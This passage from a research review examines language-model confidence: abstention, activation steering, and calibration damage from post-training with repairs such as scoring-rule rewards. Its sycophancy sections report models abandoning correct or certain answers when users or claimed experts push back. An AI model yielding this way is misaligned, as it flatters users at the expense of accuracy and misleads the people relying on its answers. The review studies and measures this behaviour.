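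However, a model can use its confidence consistently and still gain little. The result here was not very selective, since correct answers fell from 637 to 300 while wrong ones fell from 363 to 134. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B (the numbers passed between its layers). They averaged the activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed 500 other questions, a technique called *activation steering*. The model normally abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Using a statistical breakdown,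 they attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability between the real answers and the abstain option, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers ranked questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option. The steering direction could therefore reflect a general tendency to pick "abstain" as well as any estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

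The last experiment shows that a model does not necessarily act on the confidence threshold in its instructions, which matters for gates such as Bui's rule of keeping any claim at 0.5 or above. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tested 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

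Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for token-probability confidence, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models therefore seem to use both measures when deciding whether to abstain.

Abstaining differs from resisting criticism. When a model decides whether to abstain, the prompt explicitly allows it to hold back, and the choice depends only on its own view of the question. After a critique, it has to weigh its confidence against a message that says it is wrong. GPT-4o abstained in an orderly way in this study, but in the earlier one it gave up more than four-fifths of its answers when an adviser disagreed. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did not test whether steering a model towards high confidence would also make it defend a correct draft.

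### Yielding when certain

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured models' uncertainty and then pushed back on their answers. Their method, MUSE, asks a model the same ten-option question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model among the seven tested) and records how the answers are distributed. If all the answers are the same, they class the model as certain. They then offer the model four of the options, let it choose one, and suggest a fifth that is always wrong. In the neutral version, the user only asks the model to consider the alternative and decide between the two.

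The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model switched to the wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Average of seven models, certain | Average of seven models, uncertain | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 | 13.9 | 29.9 |

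Models gave up their answers more often when they were uncertain, sometimes far more often. In economics, Llama 3.3 70B gave up 7.0% of its certain answers and 77.2% of its uncertain ones. But models also gave up many answers they were certain of. On medical diagnosis, the average model abandoned more than a quarter of the answers it had given every time, switching to a wrong option backed by no argument.

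Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model gives up an answer it is certain of. That label fits the neutral prompt, which contains no evidence beyond the fact that somebody mentioned another option. It fits less well in their variant where "the attending physician" or a panel of senior economists proposes the answer, because an expert's opinion is evidence and might reasonably sway even a confident model. Claimed authority made GPT-5.4's switching rise more steeply with uncertainty, while for Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B it raised only the rate of switching under certainty. Models also switched more at every level of certainty when the suggestion was more plausible, meaning it was the wrong option they had picked most often during sampling.

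A "certain" answer is a stable one, and it may still be wrong. Guo and colleagues count every switch, including those from one wrong answer to another, so their harmful-flip rate must be lower than the rates in the table. They also didn't test how often the model switches when it sees the question again with no new suggestion, so some unknown part of the switching may have happened without one.

### Borderline answers and settled ones

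*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) makes that comparison. Its protocol, SycoLens, replays a conversation with and without the user's objection and counts only the difference between the two. The study ran about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most replays used 240 short first-person stories and had the model judge whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. These judgments have no agreed correct answer, so this part of the study measures how much they shift, not whether they are wrong.

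Huang and Zhang sampled each model's judgment of each story 21 times before any pushback, and counted a story as borderline for a model if at least four samples disagreed with the majority. The message "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong" (or "acceptable", whichever contradicted the model) had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on borderline stories than on stories the model had judged the same way every time. For "I don't think your answer is right", the gap was about 37 points. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 92 points on its ten borderline stories and 17.5 on its unanimous ones.

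In the three models that the opinion moved most (Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna), however, unanimous stories were far more numerous, at 175 to 223 of the 240, and accounted for 53% to 61% of the total effect. A model that gives the same answer in all 21 samples could still give the other answer up to 13% of the time. Even so, about half the yielding in these models happened where a confidence signal would have shown little or no uncertainty.

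Not every model behaves like this. When defending its usual judgment, Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable change at any level of certainty, and GPT-6 Astra changed 2 of 24,000 replies. When Huang and Zhang had GPT-6 Astra defend a judgment it gives only occasionally, it gave way in 16 of 1,100 replays with lines that disputed or insulted its answer, and in 1 of 1,100 in the other conditions, including no objection at all. The numbers are small, but a model that uses its confidence well should behave this way, holding firm on settled answers and giving way slightly more often on answers it tends to reject.

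How easily a model yields also depends on the kind of critique. The ranking of models by how much they moved when the user stated the opposite opinion had about zero correlation with the ranking when the user merely disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points for a stated opinion and 5 for a bare objection, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22. The rankings were more similar with a yes/no answer format, though the pressure also made models more likely to say "no" regardless of the question. A gate tuned to resist one kind of pushback may therefore do little to resist another.

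The second set of tests uses arithmetic questions, which have correct answers, so the same flip rate can come from mostly correcting wrong answers or mostly abandoning right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after a stated opinion and 65 after a bare objection, because it often redid the calculation. Its replies contained fresh calculations 15% of the time without pushback and 70% to 91% of the time under most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculations under objection ended on the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 also changed its answer often, but after a stated opinion it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points. When it replied to that opinion without showing any working, it switched 98% of the time.

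Sonnet 4.6 redid the work after the objection and answered with the result, so it wasn't really using its confidence to decide whether to revise. When an answer can be recomputed, this is better than simply keeping it or giving in, but a model can't recompute something like the latitude of a city.

### Margin and push

Why would a model yield on an answer it always gives? De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, offer an account in which confidence works as a buffer. Let a be the true answer and b a false one. The model's *truth margin* is

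$$S_0 = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$$

measured with no pressure in the prompt. A claim in favour of b changes the margin by some amount, which they call the push. The model flips if the push is bigger than the margin. Suppose the margin is 3, which means odds of about 20 to 1 for the truth, or 95%. A push of 2 leaves a margin of 1, and the model still prefers the truth with about 73% probability. A push of 4 reverses the preference. Confidence protects the answer, but only against pushes up to a certain size, and a flip on a confident answer needs no special explanation beyond a large push.

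They measured both quantities in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, keeping only questions on which the model initially preferred the truth. The size of the push depended heavily on who endorsed the false answer. Models flipped 55% of the time when an expert endorsed it, 46% when a random person did, and 17% to 47% when the user did, depending on how sure the user claimed to be. When the prompt said that the user was a professor but didn't endorse any answer, fewer than 1% flipped. The claim always came in the same prompt as the question, before the model had answered, so the study tests how susceptible models are to a false claim, not how they revise a draft.

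This account helps explain how *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, affects resistance. On identical questions, tuned models flipped 16.3% of the time and untuned models 23.3%. Tuning raised the typical truth margin by 10.75 logits. It also raised the push by 2.67 logits, but tuned models spread all their scores more widely, and after adjusting for that, De Marez and colleagues found no reliable change in sensitivity to pressure. Tuned models resisted better because they started with a larger truth margin. The advantage was consistent above about 7 billion parameters, but several smaller models became easier to push after tuning.

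Training an overconfident model to be less sure of itself, which a calibrated gate may require, also reduces the margin that protects its correct answers. De Marez and colleagues suggest that such training could make a model more likely to give in to pushback even as its calibration scores improve, though they did not test this. Whether it happens should depend on how the training changes the push. If the margin falls from 3 to 1.5 and the push stays at 2, an answer that used to survive now flips. If both halve, the answer still survives. Temperature scaling applied to the scores afterwards avoids this problem, because dividing all of them by the same number never changes which answer is ahead.

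### Does yielding follow the source's reliability?

A good gate should make a model more willing to change its answer when the source is better, and models already behave this way, at least when the prompt states how good the source is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on multiple-choice questions that each had already answered correctly. A source then endorsed a plausible wrong option, and the prompt said this source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. All four models adopted the source's answer more often as its stated accuracy rose. They also followed an expert or a textbook much more than the user, and the user somewhat more than an unnamed third party. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly chose the professor's.

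Together with Kumaran and colleagues' results, this suggests that quite different models adjust in the right direction. It is less clear whether they adjust by the right amount. The ideal rule requires comparing a model's switching with its confidence in each answer, which this experiment did not do, and Gemma's switching points were far off even though they moved the right way. The evidence on named news outlets, where models had to judge reliability for themselves, was also much less encouraging.

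The experiment also tested whether models agree with users to please them. Models were told either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would, and the score depended on correctness in both cases. They followed the user's false claim about equally often either way, and separate checks confirmed that they had understood who would read the reply. This fits the simpler explanation that models treat the claim as information and give it too much weight, though the habit of pleasing users may have become general enough to persist even when the user won't see the reply.

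More worryingly, the models that looked robust also tended to resist correct suggestions. In this test, the model had initially got half the questions wrong, and the suggestion on those was correct. Opus 5 adopted suggestions 21% of the time when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a source described as trustworthy, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 barely distinguished between the two sources and rejected most of the correct suggestions along with the wrong ones. The buffer could explain part of this, since a model that puts more probability on its own answers will move less whoever contradicts it. It can't explain all of it, because system prompts telling a single model not to defer to users also made it defer less to trustworthy sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87).

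### How much a threshold could remove

Language models already make crude use of their confidence when deciding whether to revise, even without training to do so. They change low-confidence answers more readily than high-confidence ones and give more weight to sources described as better. But they give too much weight to contradiction, and seeing their own draft also influences them. It is harder to tell how much less often they would give in if they used their confidence better.

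Guo and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many of GPT-5.4's switches came on questions it was certain about. The overall switching rate is a weighted average of the rates for certain and uncertain questions, so each group's share of the switches can be calculated from the three rates. In business, the model switched on 20.4% of all questions, 13.9% of the certain ones and 29.9% of the uncertain ones. This means about 59% of the questions were certain, and they account for about 40% of the switches. In economics they account for about 70%, and in the two medical sets for a little under two-thirds.

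Better confidence estimates alone would not stop a model from switching answers it is certain about. Its confidence is already at the top of the scale, so there is no doubt to correct and no room to raise the cutoff. In the seven-model averages, these switches affect 10% to 29% of certain answers, less any that are churn. Preventing them requires changing how the model's confidence affects its decision to revise.

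Software could enforce a rule that keeps every answer the model had given unanimously, whatever the model wrote after the objection. Under that rule, GPT-5.4 would change its answer on about 12% of business questions instead of 20%, and on about 2% of economics questions instead of 7%. In the three models that Huang and Zhang's users influenced most, the same rule would block somewhat more than half of the total effect. The rest of the effect is on answers the model is unsure of, which a gate is supposed to let it reconsider. Keeping those answers too would require lowering the confidence threshold so far that the gate also kept answers that are often wrong.

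Locking in an answer has a downside even when the model's attempts are unanimous. On some arithmetic problems, most of Sonnet 4.6's attempts gave the wrong answer, and the objection made it redo the sum. A rule that kept the model's most consistent answer would have kept those mistakes.

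## What does post-training do to a model's confidence, and can the damage be repaired?

The rules so far use the model's confidence as it is. But turning a text predictor into an assistant changes that confidence, often for the worse.

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, tends to produce sensible probabilities. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a phrase continues a certain way 70% of the time, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving that continuation a probability of 70%. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses this argument to explain why models at this stage, called *base models*, are usually well calibrated. Post-training replaces this penalty with objectives that don't reward accurate probabilities in the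 same way.

### Why post-training distorts confidence

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts each question several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Right answers typically earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), makes attempts that score above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%, so nothing in the reward keeps that probability close to the model's real chance of being right.

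*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that this leads to overconfidence. The expected reward is the total probability on right responses, so it is highest when all the probability is on one right response, but it is just as high when the probability is spread over several. The proof therefore shows only that collapsing onto one right response doesn't lower the expected reward, not that the collapse must happen.

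Developers also train on human preferences, often through a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which replies people like. Leng and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), found that reward models often score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies without a reward model. Its loss depends on how much probability the preferred reply has gained relative to the rejected one, so, as Xie and colleagues point out, it doesn't tie the probability of either reply to how often that reply is right.

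Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, repeat a point from Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so training for high scores also encourages guessing. Calibration results would expose this, but few developers publish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

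### How much confidence changes

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They treated the probability a model gave to each option as its confidence in that option. Average ECE rose from 0.06 in the base versions to 0.22 in the chat versions, while accuracy rose by about five points. Most of the increase in ECE came from the training, because ECE still averaged 0.19 when the researchers prompted the chat versions with plain text instead of user and assistant turns. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B. The comparison covers all of post-training at once, so it doesn't show which step is responsible.

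Ma and colleagues looked at one step by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the model's mean token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Yet its ECE, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Accuracy had risen by 11 points while confidence was already near its ceiling of 1, so the average gap narrowed even though the model had become surer of its mistakes. To capture this, they also report a measure restricted to groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (Their formula would never let this measure exceed ECE, so the published figures probably average over the overconfident answers alone.)

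Three other groups have run similar training that rewards only correctness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also used Qwen3-8B and mathematics problems. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on mathematics with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on seven tasks, including trivia, arithmetic and news classification.

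| Study | Confidence measure | Tested on | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Token probability | Mathematics | 0.311, 0.248 | 0.796, 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues | Stated | Mathematics | 0.435, 0.372 | 0.609, 0.532 |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated | Mathematics | 0.344, 0.315 | 0.719, 0.732 |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated | Other reasoning and factual questions | 0.469, 0.515 | 0.657, 0.642 |
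| Wu and colleagues | Stated | Very hard mathematics | 0.632, 0.560 | 0.715, 0.786 |
| Xie and colleagues | Probability of "yes, this is correct" or of the chosen label | The seven training tasks | 0.163, 0.135 | 0.806, 0.809 |

ECE fell whenever the test resembled the training, and rose only when Wang and colleagues' model was tested on kinds of question it had not trained on. (Wu and colleagues use a smoothed version of ECE.) These results don't show that reinforcement learning is good for calibration, since most of the errors remain large and all the models had already been through post-training before these experiments. AUROC, which matters more to a gate, rose in some cases and fell in others. The worst case is the stated confidence of Ma and colleagues' model, whose AUROC ended at 0.532, barely above chance. The same training left token-probability confidence at 0.749, so a model's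 stated confidence can lose discrimination while another signal still has it.

Chat models also report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four MMLU options in turn in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was in that option. Confidence was higher when the option was in the assistant's message, by 16 points measured with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with phrases from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2 the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Because the test used all four options, three-quarters of the answers in the assistant's message were wrong. A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged between 198% and 315% for the assistant's answers, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% for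 the user's.

This agrees with what Kumaran and colleagues found when Gemma could see its own first answer. The wording may explain part of the new result, because at least one prompt used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the draft as a user's message when asking for confidence, which lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method, with no training. They measured calibration, not AUROC, so it is unclear how much better the lower confidence scores separate right drafts from wrong ones.

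### What happens to the gate

In a hypothetical set of 100 drafts, the model gives 50 a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.4, and 20 of those are right. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 keeps the first group, including its 5 errors, and sends the second group back for revision. If revision fixes 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 10% of right ones, it fixes 9 drafts and spoils 2, a net gain of 7.

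Now suppose post-training pushes every reported confidence to 0.95, so that the model, like model X earlier, gives every answer the same confidence. The gate revises nothing and leaves all 35 errors in place. Rescaling every report to 0.65, the true share of right answers, would cut ECE from 0.30 to zero. But all 100 drafts would still have the same confidence, so the gate would revise either all of them, for a net gain of 4, or none.

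Suppose instead that post-training moves the first group to 0.97 and the second to 0.92. At a threshold of 0.7, the gate again triggers no revisions, and ECE is 0.295, almost the same as in the previous case. But the two groups still have different confidence levels, so raising the threshold to 0.95 restores all of the gate's original decisions. AUROC is 0.775, as it was before post-training.

The Qwen3-4B model that Xie and colleagues started from resembles the second case but is more extreme. They sorted its answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, into tenths by confidence. The lowest tenth had an average confidence of 0.79 and was right 41% of the time. The next averaged 0.994 and was right 52% of the time. The other eight all averaged 1.000 to three decimal places, although their accuracy ranged from 66% to 98%.

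Xie and colleagues then used confidence to decide when the model should look up documents for a trivia question, a decision similar to whether to revise a draft. With the original model, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After they repaired the calibration, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. The repair improved control over how many questions the model looked up much more than it improved the choice of which ones. At a lookup rate of about 20%, accuracy rose by 8.3 points with the repaired model and 7.9 with the original.

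### Rescaling

The easiest repair is to correct the model's confidence scores afterwards without retraining it, for example by temperature scaling. Dividing the log-odds by 3 turns the 0.97 and 0.92 in the example into 0.76 and 0.69, and ECE falls from 0.295 to 0.22. No temperature can fully correct the example, because dividing positive log-odds never makes them negative, so the 0.92 can't fall below 0.5 even though the accuracy there is 0.4. A correction that also shifts the log-odds can map 0.97 to 0.9 and 0.92 to 0.4. Fitting it requires answers whose correctness is known, and it holds only while new questions resemble the ones used for fitting.

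Moving the threshold is enough if the critic is always the same, but weighing confidence against different critics' records takes calibrated probabilities.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using five sets of factual questions. The last row shows the reward explained below.

| Repair | Exactly right answers | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 |
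|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking whether the answer is true (P(True)) | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| One temperature for all questions | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| A temperature for each question | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Fine-tuning on numerical confidence targets | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Fine-tuning on four confidence levels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
| Reward for honest confidence | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

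Temperature scaling halved ECE without reducing accuracy, but the model's confidence in most of its wrong answers stayed above 0.5. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would still not revise them.

More elaborate corrections after training can fail too. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from the token statistics of their GRPO model. The network's AUROC was 0.575, well below the 0.749 of the model's own token probabilities.

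### Fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers using the same penalty as in its original training, so the model should learn probabilities that match frequencies. Xie and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. They trained it for another 1,600 steps with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO, using the same 35,000 examples from the seven tasks each time.

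| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Only supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration, and it also improved discrimination. Xie and colleagues say GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but ECE fell under both methods and only DPO lowered AUROC. The comparison is stronger evidence that these methods fail to undo earlier damage than that they cause it.

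The fine-tuning examples included the model's own right and wrong solutions, labeled as such, so that it learned to judge its work. For arithmetic and trivia, the training answers were correct solutions that the model had written. Fine-tuning on the dataset's human-written solutions cut accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%. Accuracy on trivia fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

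Guo, Gu and colleagues found a larger relative drop in exactly right answers, from 24.5% to 21.1% or 22.4%, and a smaller gain in calibration. They fine-tuned a different model on different targets, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that the outcome depends on the training setup. Xie and colleagues measured the repair only on the kinds of task they had trained on.

### A reward that makes honesty pay

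Another approach keeps reinforcement learning and changes what it rewards. The model answers and then states a confidence p. It earns 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. Let a be the chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$a(2p - p^2) + (1-a)(-p^2) = 2ap - p^2 = a^2 - (p-a)^2$$

In the last form, the reward is largest when p = a, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being correct. If that chance is 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for reporting 0.6, 0.24 for reporting 0.95 and 0.27 for reporting 0.3. Rewards with this property are called *strictly proper scoring rules*, and this one is the Brier score with a reward for correctness added.

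The reward also favours discrimination. In the 100-draft example, a model that reports 0.9 and 0.4 for the two groups receives an average reward of 0.485 per draft. A model that reports 0.65 for every draft is also perfectly calibrated but receives only 0.4225.

Other rewards that look sensible lack this property. Suppose the model judges its answer "correct" or "incorrect" and earns 1 when the judgement is accurate. If the answer is right with probability a and the model says "correct" with probability s, its expected reward is as + (1 − a)(1 − s), a straight line in s. The best choice is therefore s = 1 when a is above one half and s = 0 when it is below. Xie and colleagues used such a reward in their GRPO training, and their results on trivia questions fit this pattern. With the answers sorted by confidence into tenths, the lowest five tenths each had an average confidence of 0.011 or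 less, although up to 44% of the answers in a tenth were right. The top four tenths each averaged 1.000.

Wu and colleagues reach the same scoring rule by starting from how much risk a user will accept. Suppose a user wants answers only when the model is more than t confident. A reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. They first trained a model with a random t in each prompt. This failed because the model refused about as often whatever t was, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence p and assumed that it would answer whenever p is at least t. Averaging a rescaled version of the reward over all values of t between 0 and 1 gives 2p − p² for right answers and −p² for wrong ones.

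Qwen3-4B was trained with this reward on mathematics problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. Compared with a model trained for correctness alone, ECE fell from 0.560 to 0.177, AUROC rose from 0.786 to 0.902, and accuracy rose from 36.1% to 39.5%. PPO also produces a confidence estimate as a by-product, because it trains a second network, the *critic* (different from the critics that object to drafts), to predict the reward an answer will earn. In the model trained for correctness alone, this prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. Its ECE was only 0.061 and its AUROC was 0.881.

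In Guo, Gu and colleagues' results with the same reward (the last row of their table), much of the low ECE comes from the model having learned to state low confidence, which is usually appropriate when three answers in four are wrong. Some of it comes from the model getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Before training, its confidence averaged 0.93 on right answers and 0.84 on wrong ones, a gap of 0.09. Afterwards, the gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 across the five sets of questions. The model's internal activations at the point where it writes its confidence barely changed, which suggests that training mostly taught it to express a signal it already had.

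The same group trained a version that marks its doubts while it is still reasoning. The reward is 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If a is the chance of being right, leaving the marker out gives a higher expected reward when 7a − 2 exceeds 3.5a, that is, when a is above 57%. From their figures, the trained model used the marker in about 82% of its wrong responses and 36% of its right ones. These correspond to the hit rate and false-alarm rate of a bare objection, so a marker divides the odds that the answer is right by about 2.3.

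### Separating confidence from reasoning

Ma and colleagues argue that using one reward for both accuracy and calibration makes the two goals interfere. If a model's confidence is at all informative, its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes the right answers more likely and so raises average confidence, but an overconfident model needs its average confidence to fall.

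The DCPO method has the model write its reasoning and answer before its confidence, and rewards each part separately. Correctness drives the updates to the reasoning tokens, and the accuracy of the confidence drives the updates to the confidence tokens. The confidence target is a weighted average of the model's success rate over eight attempts at the question and the correctness of the current attempt. The success rate is a steadier signal, while the correctness of the current attempt lets the model distinguish between its own attempts.

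Averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. GRPO alone reached 60.4%, with an ECE of 0.248 for token probabilities and 0.372 for stated confidence. Removing the separation from DCPO while keeping the rest lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258.

DCPO's reward for confidence is the negative distance between the stated confidence and the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the target were only 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the best report would again be 1 or 0. Mixing in the group's success rate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With equal weights and a true 0.7 chance of being right, the target is about 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one, and a model that can't tell whether its answer is right does best by reporting 0.85. In practice the harm was small. A version trained only on individual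 correctness still had an ECE of 0.138 after about 120 steps.

Whether a single reward reduces accuracy is in dispute. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the scoring-rule reward, called RLCR, reached 56.5% accuracy, about four points below GRPO. But the GRPO model's accuracy fell to 57.4% when it had to state a confidence with its answer, so the loss is about one point when both models state their confidence. That loss came from the hardest problems. RLCR scored 32.8% against 40.0% on the 2024 AIME and 24.1% against 28.3% on the 2025 AIME, but it scored higher on the three easier benchmarks.

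The reward formula suggests a reason. A right answer earns 2p more than a wrong one, where p is the model's stated confidence, so when the model honestly states a confidence of 0.1, a right answer adds only 0.2. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which should offset much of this effect, so the formula is at most part of the explanation.

The other studies found no loss of accuracy. RLCR reached 65.3% on Wang and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks, against 64.2% for training on correctness alone, and Wu and colleagues' accuracy also rose. Wang and colleagues also tested DCPO, which had a lower ECE than RLCR on mathematics (0.122 against 0.145) but also a lower AUROC (0.782 against 0.824). The case for using a separate reward is therefore weak when the confidence is meant for a gate.

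### Models favour a few high numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model writes. Wang and colleagues collected ten answers per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. They show that training pushes on any value in proportion to how often the model already writes it. A model that nearly always writes 0.95 would get a higher reward for writing 0.4 on a hard question, but it seldom tries 0.4 and so seldom learns this.

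In one study, expected calibration error (ECE) fell during RLCR training, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, didn't rise because the model mostly shifted between a few dominant confidence values. The trained model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easy one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

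The remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, right attempts get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model practises the whole range of confidence levels. It learns confidence from every attempt but reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't copy its own mistakes.

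| Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

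The RLCR-only row shows that the reward improved AUROC on average, despite the flat curve during training. Fine-tuning before RLCR improved AUROC further and also helped the four other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried.

The format of the confidence also affects the result. With RLCR alone, a choice of "low", "medium" or "high" gave an AUROC of 0.736 on mathematics, whole numbers from 0 to 9 gave 0.790, and two-decimal probabilities gave 0.818. On other kinds of question, the finer formats still separated right answers from wrong ones better, but their ECE was worse (0.328 for probabilities against 0.241 for words). Guo, Gu and colleagues also found decimals better than whole numbers in a test on 500 questions, where 3.0% of wrong answers had a confidence above 0.5 with decimals and 25.5% did with whole numbers.

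A gate like Bui's needs a probability for each claim in a draft, but training on final answers gives only weak guidance about these probabilities. Wu and colleagues combined the claims' confidences into one confidence for the whole answer and applied the scoring rule to it. Multiplying them can give a wrong answer a suitably low confidence while every step still looks sound, since ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to 0.11. Using the lowest confidence instead makes the model mark down its weakest step. With GPT-5 judging whether each claim was right, this version had a claim-level AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.741 for multiplication and 0.617 before training, but its ECE was still 0.258.

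### Carrying the repair to new tasks

The repairs lose much of their effect on questions unlike those in training, which a gate will have to handle. In Wang and colleagues' table, the combined method's ECE rises from 0.086 on mathematics to 0.182 on other questions, and its AUROC drops from 0.863 to 0.713. Supervised fine-tuning alone transferred worst. On the other questions, it nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so a gate with a well-chosen threshold would have done better with the original model.

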